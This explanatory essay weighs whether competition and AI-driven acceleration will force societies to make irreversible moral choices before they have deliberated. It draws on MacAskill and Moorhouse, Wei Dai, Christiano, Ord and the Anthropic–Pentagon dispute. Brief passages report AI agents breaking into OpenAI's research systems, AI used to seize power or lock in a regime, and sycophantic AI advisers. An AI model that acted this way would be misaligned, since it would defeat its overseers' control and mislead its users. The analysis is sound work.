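# Competition, Speed and Moral Deliberation in the Transition to Advanced AI

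## What the worry is and where it came from

Companies and governments competing to build and use advanced AI may have to answer hard moral questions before anyone has had time to think them through. These questions include whether a machine may decide to kill a person and whether AI systems can be wronged. Later generations may find some of the answers very hard to reverse. Writers on AI safety and moral philosophy have discussed this problem under various names since at least the 2010s. It differs from the better-known fear that AI systems will escape human control, because it would remain even if they did exactly what people told them to do.

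A dispute in early 2026 is a small, real example. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order was part of an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and already supplied the military, wanted two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person in the decision. Hegseth gave the company until a Friday evening in late February to give way. By then, Common Dreams reported, its competitor xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to one. Anthropic's chief executive set out its refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The government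 then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). The judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

The contract raises the moral question of whether it is ever right to let a machine decide to kill someone, which nobody could settle by a Friday evening. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman said the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, so the dispute was at least partly about who may set the limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* lists the lab, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates. Under "any lawful use", the law would set the limits, but Amodei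 complained that the law lags behind AI. He pointed out in his statement that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

### The terms

*Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021) provides two terms for describing such cases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses "deliberation" for thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with and learning from others, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. "Competition" covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. A group that has to win will delegate to whichever AI is available first and adopt whatever ideology spreads best, while a group that is deliberating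 would delegate only when it trusted an AI's judgement above its own. Christiano admits that the two overlap, because people learn from each other's good arguments in the same conversations that give them a motive to mislead each other.

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the research, economic and military work that people do now. It may include an intelligence explosion, which is very fast technological progress caused by AI doing the work of researchers, including research on AI itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it is more likely than not that a century's worth of progress will happen in under ten years.

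A philosophically loaded decision is a practical decision whose right answer depends on an unsettled question of ethics or philosophy. Some of the hardest cases involve digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences and interests of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build AI systems in vast numbers without knowing or agreeing whether they are sentient. Even a complete science of sentience would not settle what death means for a being that someone can restore from a saved copy. It would also leave open how to assign votes, since a rule of one vote per running copy would give most political power to whichever being copied itself fastest. Yet companies and parliaments cannot wait for philosophers to resolve these questions, because running the systems as ordinary software is itself a decision about how to treat them.

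An irreversible choice is one that later people could not undo, or could undo only with great sacrifice. Lock-in occurs when certain values, rulers or rules become very hard to change for a very long time. A regime might achieve it by staffing its army and civil service with AI systems that are always loyal, and copying their values unchanged into each new generation of systems.

A decision can be philosophically loaded without being irreversible. A parliament can repeal a badly reasoned law on the welfare of AI systems, unless the law has become entrenched. The Pentagon contract is a mixed case, because either party can end it but any killing it leads to can't be undone. Governments are also setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. The worry is greatest when a decision is both loaded and irreversible,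 and has to be made before deliberation has progressed very far.

### Three ways to run out of time

The simplest cause of a shortage is that technology speeds up events but not human thought, conversations or electoral calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if everything in history ran ten times faster, including human thought, the same things would happen sooner and nothing else would change. To illustrate the mismatch, they ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025, with all its inventions, lived by people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

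Some testimony suggests that haste of this kind changes decisions. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that a choice made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At ten times the speed, the entire crisis would have lasted 31 hours. This is one participant's recollection, and it concerns strategy more than ethics, though the two are hard to separate in a nuclear crisis. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar present-day concern from a September 2026 hearing in Washington, where critics warned that AI may pick military targets faster than people can verify them. Even a world government with no rivals would face this problem if it let its technology advance faster than it could deliberate.

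A rival's progress can also set a deadline. There may otherwise be plenty of time, but a competitor will use any delay to get ahead. Hegseth is unusually frank about this in his January memorandum. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He asks for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

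The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which the same reasoning appeared. One team held that the US should not slow down while waiting for Congress to write proper legislation, because technological inferiority was the greatest danger. Its opponents agreed that fast development was crucial, but questioned whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation. Such a deadline depends partly on belief, because it binds a government that thinks its rival is close, whether or not the rival is. It can also lower standards over time. Where caution slows growth, the least scrupulous competitors gain ground, and the others relax their rules to keep up.

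Finally, someone else may act first and remove the option. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that goes to whoever acts first. The settlement of space is an extreme example. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, the first to arrive could hold them indefinitely, and a society still debating how to share them out would be too late to claim them.

The chance to make a fair agreement can disappear in the same way. Suppose the United States and China do not yet know which of them will first build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's later power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. The average share is the same, but a country can get most of what it cares about with the first fifth. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign such an agreement.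 Christiano makes the point with two people, Alice and Bob, who would gladly have promised to respect each other while neither knew who would end up stronger. But they negotiate at a comfortable pace while the competition runs at full speed, and one of them is far ahead by the time they are ready to agree.

The three causes call for different remedies. Better tools for thinking help with the first even if nobody slows down. An agreement between two rivals can address the second by removing the deadline they have set each other. Neither remedy does much about the third, an outsider who is free to take what the others are still discussing. A careful actor who waits alone may gain time in the first case, but it falls behind in the second and may lose the chance to choose in the third.

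### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If researchers solved that problem completely, a government that wrongly believed some class of beings did not matter would have an AI workforce that acted on that belief without tiring or objecting. For this reason, Dale and Saad doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that human preferences are the right target for AI, and they note that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists.

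An obvious reply is that people could ask their obedient AI systems for moral advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this, and agree that many problems can wait for better AI. Their exceptions are mostly about timing. A group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and would then control the stronger systems that could have helped restore the balance of power. Advice also helps only if people are willing to listen. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty. An AI adviser built to please its user would make that even easier.

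### Dai's argument and its descendants

The worry owes much of its present form to Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. His starting point is that a good long-term future appears to depend on right answers to many philosophical questions, and that people find those questions hard. He lists the ways he knows in which things could still go well:

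1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning (he calls this solving metaphilosophy) and program in the method.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and spends thousands or millions of years on the problems.
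5. AI systems remain corrigible, that is, open to direction and correction by their users. Enough of those users care about philosophy, and the systems keep them safe, with a fair share of the universe, until they have worked it out.

Given human weaknesses, "realistic competitive pressures" and the difficulty of coordination, Dai thinks something would probably go wrong along each of these routes.

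This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list is. The first commenter under the post called it an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people work on a problem for years and every approach they find looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it.

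The most probing objections came from Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on alignment research. Shah was most hopeful about the fifth route. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will also worry about their own values drifting, and that a cautious, obedient system would take care not to corrupt those values. Dai replied that AI providers compete for customers, so their systems will have to serve end users, many of whom will be neither cautious nor interested in philosophy. In a fast-moving world, a system might also need to ask its user a great many questions, and the questions themselves could change what the user values.

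They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Dai expected developers to spend more on technical ability because the market pays more for it. Shah suspected the gap might narrow, since humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves a lot of room to improve on them, but he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. The answer depends largely on whether an obedient system can help with hard philosophy, and in 2019 neither could point to much evidence.

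Dai had been making the argument for years by then, and believed he had taken the figure of thousands or millions of years from an interview with William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord built such a period into a strategy for humanity. *What is existential security*, a post made up mainly of quotations from the book, gives its three phases: reach a position where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, hold a "long reflection" on what is valuable, and only then achieve humanity's potential. A year later, Christiano thought a general pause in competition would be hard to achieve and proposed decoupling, arranging things so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who is winning. In the discussion under his post, Dai guessed that easily more than half of the future's potential value would be lost to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed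 nearer a fifth, but still rated the problem as comparable in importance to alignment, and thought it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) then extended the worry from philosophy to a long list of legal and political decisions, and tied its urgency to an intelligence explosion. Dai has since returned to the subject in an interview with Moorhouse, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. They discussed whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

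People who take the problem seriously hold four main views: that competition will force moral choices early, that the irreversible choices should wait, that competition makes waiting infeasible or harmful, and that it would be better to protect or speed up deliberation without slowing anything. They disagree mainly about which choices cannot be undone or put off, whether more time improves moral judgement, and whether rivals can slow a chosen step together.

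## The case that competition will force moral choices early

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest version of the case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025. As premises and a conclusion, their argument comes to roughly this:

1. The research effort that AI systems supply is growing hundreds of times faster than the effort that people supply.
2. AI systems will probably match the world's human researchers, taken together, within two decades and perhaps much sooner.
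3. From then on, research effort will grow fast enough to bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less, unless the main developers agree to slow down.
4. That progress will bring a century's worth of hard decisions, some of which later people will struggle to reverse.
5. Human thought, negotiation and institutions will not speed up nearly as much.
6. Competition makes it costly to wait, and rewards those who wait least.
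7. People cannot leave all of these decisions to a later, aligned superintelligence.

Therefore, people will make some lasting choices, moral ones among them, with much less deliberation than those choices need.

The argument depends most on the claim that human thought and institutions will lag behind, although the forecasts of speed attract most of the attention. Even if change came three times more slowly than forecast, a parliament that needs four years to pass a law would still be too slow. The claim about superintelligence matters because an AI that could deliberate for us would eliminate that lag.

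### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. In early 2025 the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of equally able systems to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

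The difference hardly matters while AI does little of the work. Suppose AI supplies one unit of research effort for every hundred from people. After a year, the total has risen by about 28 per cent. By the end of the second year, it has risen almost sixfold again, and AI is doing 85 per cent of the work. If AI and people instead start out contributing equally, a single year at these rates multiplies the total by 13.

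This arithmetic applies only once AI systems are good enough to count as researchers. A million copies of a 2019 model, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, could not have done the work of one scientist. The date of parity therefore depends on how good the systems become, and the 25-fold figure describes how fast things might move after that.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort, and people who work on the same thing at the same time each contribute less. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a simple model of economic growth. They find that achieving a century of progress in ten years requires a 600-fold rise in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

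Their cautious scenario easily clears that bar. In it, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, yet research effort still rises fivefold a year. That comes to about ten million-fold over the decade, a thousand times what they need. (Elsewhere in the paper the cautious figure is ten billion-fold.)

The least supported number is the allowance for experiments, which they assume rather than derive. Their main defence is that overall speed is an average across fields. Particle physics and drug trials could progress slowly while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology progressed quickly. If that is right, technologies made mostly of software will arrive first. People would then have to decide about machine persuasion, mass surveillance and possibly sentient programs well before, say, a drug that doubled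 the human lifespan.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI would accelerate its own progress in a lasting way, with better software helping to produce still better software. Anthropic has since reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that in the second quarter of that year its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The length of the tasks that models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing.

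OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents worked less time in total than the people in its research organisation until June. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's work is not yet equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, though. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and they still set the priorities.

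The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

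Even a doubling might understate AI's contribution. The blogger Linch points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that AI assistance speeds up research but does not by itself supply more chips or data. Research also has steep diminishing returns. For overall progress to double, research itself must therefore have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year.

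Other results make that extrapolation look naive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic found a similar weakness in judgement. When an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model suggested a better next step 64 per cent of the time, but when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat that choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

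So AI is already speeding up AI research, though nobody has measured well by how much. This evidence supports the premises about AI research effort more firmly than what MacAskill and Moorhouse had in 2025. It gives less support to the prediction of a century's technological progress in a decade. One company's models improving twice as fast, on tasks that mostly have clear answers, is a much smaller change than technology as a whole advancing ten times as fast.

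### Thirteen days in thirty-one hours

At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum, and that the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

These numbers are frightening only because Kennedy and Arkhipov still think at their old speed. The other version of the thought experiment creates the same mismatch by keeping technology at its real pace and having people awake for only 100 minutes a day. Most of us are awake for about 1,000 minutes, so each new weapon or medicine would have received about a tenth of the thought, and the decisions would have been worse.

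The Cuban missile crisis may be a misleading model of acceleration. Faster progress would not make cargo ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster, so some crises would unfold at their old speed, but there would be more of them each year. A government could have the full 13 days for each one and still do badly, because it would face the next before it had learned much from the last.

Dario Amodei thinks politics is already falling behind in this way. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act. In that time, he writes, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. *The Adolescence of Technology*, another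 of his 2026 essays, puts their speed at 10 to 100 times that of a human. He welcomes the recent moves to regulate AI but fears they are at least a year behind.

Amodei also argues that a few years ago even willing legislators would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says a company with a fixed list of requirements can easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. People face the same difficulty with moral questions. They can start thinking now about whether software could suffer, but they have to do so before they have seen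 the software in question.

Amodei runs one of the companies setting the pace he worries about, and he published the essay alongside legislative proposals that Anthropic intends to fund. Both are reasons to be wary of his remedies. His claim that AI development is moving faster than legislation is easier to accept, since anyone can compare the dates of model releases and laws.

### What competition adds

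Slowing down is the obvious response to the problem of speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes that the world keeps building AI without a collective agreement to slow down, and competition is a large part of why that might happen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. These views are consistent, and a company whose leaders hold both will probably continue the research. In the same month, Amodei called for companies to slow frontier development together, but most of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) depends on other companies and governments joining in.

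Competition can also lower the world's moral standards without anyone changing their mind, because careful countries can lose economic share to less careful ones. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies, but one grows a fifth more slowly because it refuses to take dangerous shortcuts or gives legal protection to digital minds. At ordinary rates, say 1.6 per cent a year against 2 per cent, the careful country still has 49 per cent of their combined output after ten years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can build factories and more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. If the careless country doubles its output every year and the careful one every 15 months, the careful country's share falls to 20 per cent in a decade.

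In this example, the less scrupulous country ends up owning most of the world, even though neither country has become less scrupulous. In a race to the bottom, the more scrupulous country expects this and drops its protections to keep up. Fast growth makes both outcomes more likely, because a disadvantage that a country could once have accepted for moral reasons might now end its status as a great power.

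Whoever gets ahead can then make the lead permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples of how this could happen on Earth. A leading country or company could buy up rare minerals before others understood their value. It could build huge solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear, or use its temporary influence to write regulations that keep later entrants out. They also point to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. Grabs like these settle who owns resources before people have had much debate about who should own them.

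Competition can rush people's answers to moral questions, and it can also distort them. A company that sells AI workers has a reason to train them to deny having feelings, whether or not they have any.

Competition also has benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit it with much of human progress, because it has driven down prices and rewarded true ideas in science. They also expect that users who can choose freely between AI models will prefer honest ones. This seems most likely where users can check a model's answers, as with weather forecasts or code. Users usually can't check answers to moral questions, so a model that agrees with them may sell better.

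### Leaving the hard questions to superintelligence

Someone could accept all of this and still think that alignment is the only thing people need to prepare for. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, it will take over, and our views on ethics will make little difference. If it is aligned, it can do centuries of moral philosophy in an afternoon and tell us what it finds. This is the best reply to the argument because it implies that AI's speed would solve the problem of having too little time to deliberate.

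MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in expanding the search for medicines by hand today if AI is about to transform it, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But some problems, such as an early seizure of power, could arrive before the AI that might solve them. AI good enough to fill public debate with persuasive falsehoods might also arrive before anyone has AI good enough to help govern its use.

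Some opportunities will also disappear before superintelligence arrives, such as a deal between rivals who do not yet know which of them will win. Other preparations, such as negotiating a treaty, can take years even with superb advice. Most of the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office some time earlier, and they will rely on what they had already learned about the subject. In early 2025, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Superintelligent advice could likewise exist for some time before the people who need it are allowed to read it.

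Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps that stay slow limit how much faster the whole process can get. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose a parliament spends nine months on research and drafting for a decision and one month on debate and votes. An AI that did the research and drafting a hundred times faster would cut the total from ten months to just over one. If debate and votes took five of the ten months, speeding up the research and drafting could at most halve the total.

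Anthropic applies the same law to a future in which AI builds its own successors, observing that more intelligence still wouldn't make it possible to hold an election early or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". The law limits technology too. When Claude began to produce most of Anthropic's code, human reviewers became the new bottleneck, and the company now has Claude review proposed changes as well. That remedy is harder to copy in politics, because citizens who let a machine vote for them give something up even if it votes wisely, while a company loses nothing by letting a machine check code if the machine does it well.

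Someone has to decide what to align a superintelligence with before anyone can ask it for moral advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its makers have told it to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. They also ask what it should do when being honest would cause harm. AI companies already have to answer such questions while competing to release their next model. They can change their answers in a later model, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that standards set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

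These replies are convincing about some decisions, but not about most of the deepest moral ones. A coup or a missed treaty isn't a philosophical mistake, and a wise AI could still help people work out the ethics of digital minds afterwards. But by then, earlier events may have determined who gets to ask the AI for advice and whether they care about the answer. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about who will make the moral choices, and under what rules, than as a prediction that humanity must settle its ethics within ten years.

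### If progress is slower or institutions are quicker

AI progress could still stall. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but says that larger training runs may not produce good research judgement and that chips or electricity could run short. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 is less definite. It warns that faster progress could outrun risk testing, but also says there are reasons progress could slow down. Amodei acknowledges that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

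A moderate slowdown would weaken the argument but not defeat it. At three times the historical pace, the missile crisis would last a little over four days and a century of technology would take 33 years. That is enough time for eight US presidential terms instead of two and a half, and for a child born at the start to grow up and vote on the results. People could try out a law on AI welfare, see what went wrong and amend it, which is how societies have usually handled new moral problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation they recommend takes few resources, so the world loses little by doing it even if the intelligence explosion never comes.

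Institutions can also act faster than their critics expect. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a central stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On 7 August the company put extra restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week it cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59 per cent in the training work it analysed. But other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

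Governments have also responded well to emergencies. In under seven years after World War II, they set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had to do it in eight months. Amodei sees a similar opening in 2026. He says that visible dangers and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act, and that good policies might pass much faster than usual.

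But people act fastest in an emergency when they already agree on what they want. Nobody at OpenAI needed a theory of ethics to see that its agents should not be breaking into its systems, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. People do not agree on whether a machine may decide to kill someone, and the Pentagon could rewrite its AI contracts quickly because it did not wait for an answer.

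## The case for postponing irreversible choices

People who face a permanent decision they do not yet understand can try to put it off. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the long reflection, the middle phase of Toby Ord's strategy for humanity. More modest proposals would delay a single decision for a few years while everything else continues.

### The long reflection

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord argues that a well-coordinated humanity would proceed in three phases. It would first deal with immediate dangers and set up safeguards against future ones, then decide how best to use its resources, and only then use them. Safety comes first because later generations can work out what an ideal world looks like only if this world survives. The decision comes before the action because people may be unable to revise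 what they do with the universe.

Ord sets no length, and says the reflection could be "as long as it needs to be". In the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda* (2019), Hilary Greaves and her co-authors suggest "perhaps tens of thousands of years", but leave open whether humanity will ever be in a position where that is worth doing. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), William MacAskill imagines ten billion people working on the problem for 10,000 years. In another interview that year, quoted in Michael Aird's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he suggested "a million years or something".

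None of these numbers comes from an estimate of how long moral philosophy takes. MacAskill reasons from proportion. Since humanity may last for billions of years, he compares 10,000 years to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. This comparison understates the time, because if humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years correspond to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

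MacAskill wants the time because people have so often been confident and wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and devoted to ethics, yet he defended slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes of a similar size, and would rather we find them before we spread them across the galaxy.

Most of ordinary life would go on during the reflection. When a reader feared that only a totalitarian world government could enforce it, Aird replied in the comments under his post that people would have to refrain only from actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. They could still do anything minor, and anything they were already very confident was good. MacAskill gives examples of improvements that nearly every moral view would welcome, including a better understanding of the world, more empathy, more free time and more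 cooperation. He rules out moving to the stars, or building civilisation "in one particular way".

Although MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, he says it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems running the economy to work out what is right and then do it. He would have the systems do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over gradually across a very long period.

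The reflection might not end in agreement. Ord says that if ethics depends on what each person likes, people should look for the best achievable compromise. MacAskill has considered giving ten billion people equal shares of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thinks this would go fairly well, but worries that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might not find it. Ord wants a result that people would still accept in a thousand years, and admits that political debate today falls far below that standard.

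MacAskill places the long reflection in a world with far more technology and "vast intelligence", after most of the AI transition has already happened, so it is not a plan for pausing AI. Companies and governments may make some of the lasting choices during the transition, before the reflection begins. Anyone who wants the reflection therefore also has reason to want shorter postponements that keep the important options open until then.

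### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. If people decide not to settle a distant galaxy this century, they can still do so in the next, but if they settle it under bad rules, they may never be able to recall the settlers. The Global Priorities Institute states that it is rational to delay an important, irreversible decision when you will soon learn something relevant to it.

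Suppose, for example, that a government is considering giving digital minds a permanent right to vote. The policy has a 60 per cent chance of being right and adding 100 units of value, and a 40 per cent chance of being a disaster and destroying 100. Acting now brings 20 units on average. If a few decades of study would reveal the answer for certain, the government would go ahead only if the policy was right, and the average would rise to 60. Waiting is then worth 40 units, minus any value lost through the delay.

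Study rarely gives certain answers. If it gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, the average would be 40 units, still twice the average from acting now. If it was right only 60 per cent of the time, the average would fall to 20, and the government would have gained nothing by waiting. Delay has option value only if the thinking done in the meantime is good enough to change the decision.

The later decision-makers must also pay attention to what they learn. The Global Priorities Institute notes that future generations may have different values from ours, so deferring to them is a little like hiring an agent whose goals may differ from our own. In the example, suppose study gives the right answer four times in five, but there is an even chance that the next government ignores it and grants the vote anyway. The average drops from 40 units to 30. Some changes in values would be welcome,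 since the point of waiting is to let people change their minds for good reasons, but propaganda and conquest can also change values.

Lukas Gloor, in an essay that Aird quotes at length, thinks advocates of option value have exaggerated it for this reason. Gloor writes about moral views that give most weight to preventing terrible suffering. Someone might tell people with such views to make sure humanity survives, because wise descendants can always decide not to colonise space if that would be bad. Gloor replies that this option helps when careful, compassionate people are in charge, which is when it is least needed, because they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before any such people have a say.

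Gloor thinks option value has some worth, but he objects to relying on survival alone to preserve it. His objection counts much less against a ban on a specific irreversible act, since such a ban is meant to stop events from passing the point of no return. But an open option can also go unused. Ord describes a humanity that stays on a bad path for millions of years and never turns back, though it could at any time.

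### What a century of waiting costs

Waiting wastes resources, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses them. By Paul Christiano's rough estimate, each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value. By that estimate, waiting *T* years is worthwhile if it raises the expected share of that value that people achieve by more than *T* / 1,000,000,000. For a century, the threshold is one part in ten million.

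Almost any improvement in the decision would outweigh the loss from delay. If a century of extra thought recovered a thousandth of the fifth that Christiano expects humanity to lose through bad deliberation, the gain would be 2,000 times the loss from delay.

Because the stars will last so long, delay would waste only a minute fraction of all possible lives, but the absolute number still sounds appalling. If our supercluster of galaxies contains ten trillion stars, and each could support ten billion people who live for a century, every second of delay would prevent more than 30 trillion possible lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in 2003, and recalls in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of losing everything. At Christiano's rate, cutting that risk by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million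 years.

Christiano offered his figure in an online discussion and did not derive it in detail. But even if the true loss is a thousand times higher, a century of delay loses only one part in ten thousand. A more serious weakness is that the calculation counts only wasted resources and ignores the chance that a catastrophe ends the wait early.

That chance can easily dominate. If humanity runs a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying itself each year, then a century of waiting carries a 9.5 per cent chance of losing the whole future. This is almost a million times Christiano's cost. The longer the wait, the safer the world has to be first:

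| Length of the wait | Share of the future's value lost through delay | Highest yearly risk that leaves a 90% chance of surviving the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 950 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9.5 million |

Ord wants to reach safety before starting the reflection because even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time. *What is existential security* makes this point in discussing his book. A million years of philosophy would need a civilisation far safer than any so far.

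Bostrom also cites a simple model by Binder from 2021 that suggests when to stop waiting. It weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background dangers people face until the launch. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. People could treat a moral decision in roughly the same way, and keep thinking as long as another year improves the decision by more than it endangers them. But nobody knows how to measure either quantity for a question like the moral status of software.

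### The people who die in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day, and many of them might live if superintelligence arrived sooner and cured their diseases. These deaths count for very little in a calculation that includes trillions of future lives, so Bostrom leaves future lives out and asks what would be best for people alive now.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, so it lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

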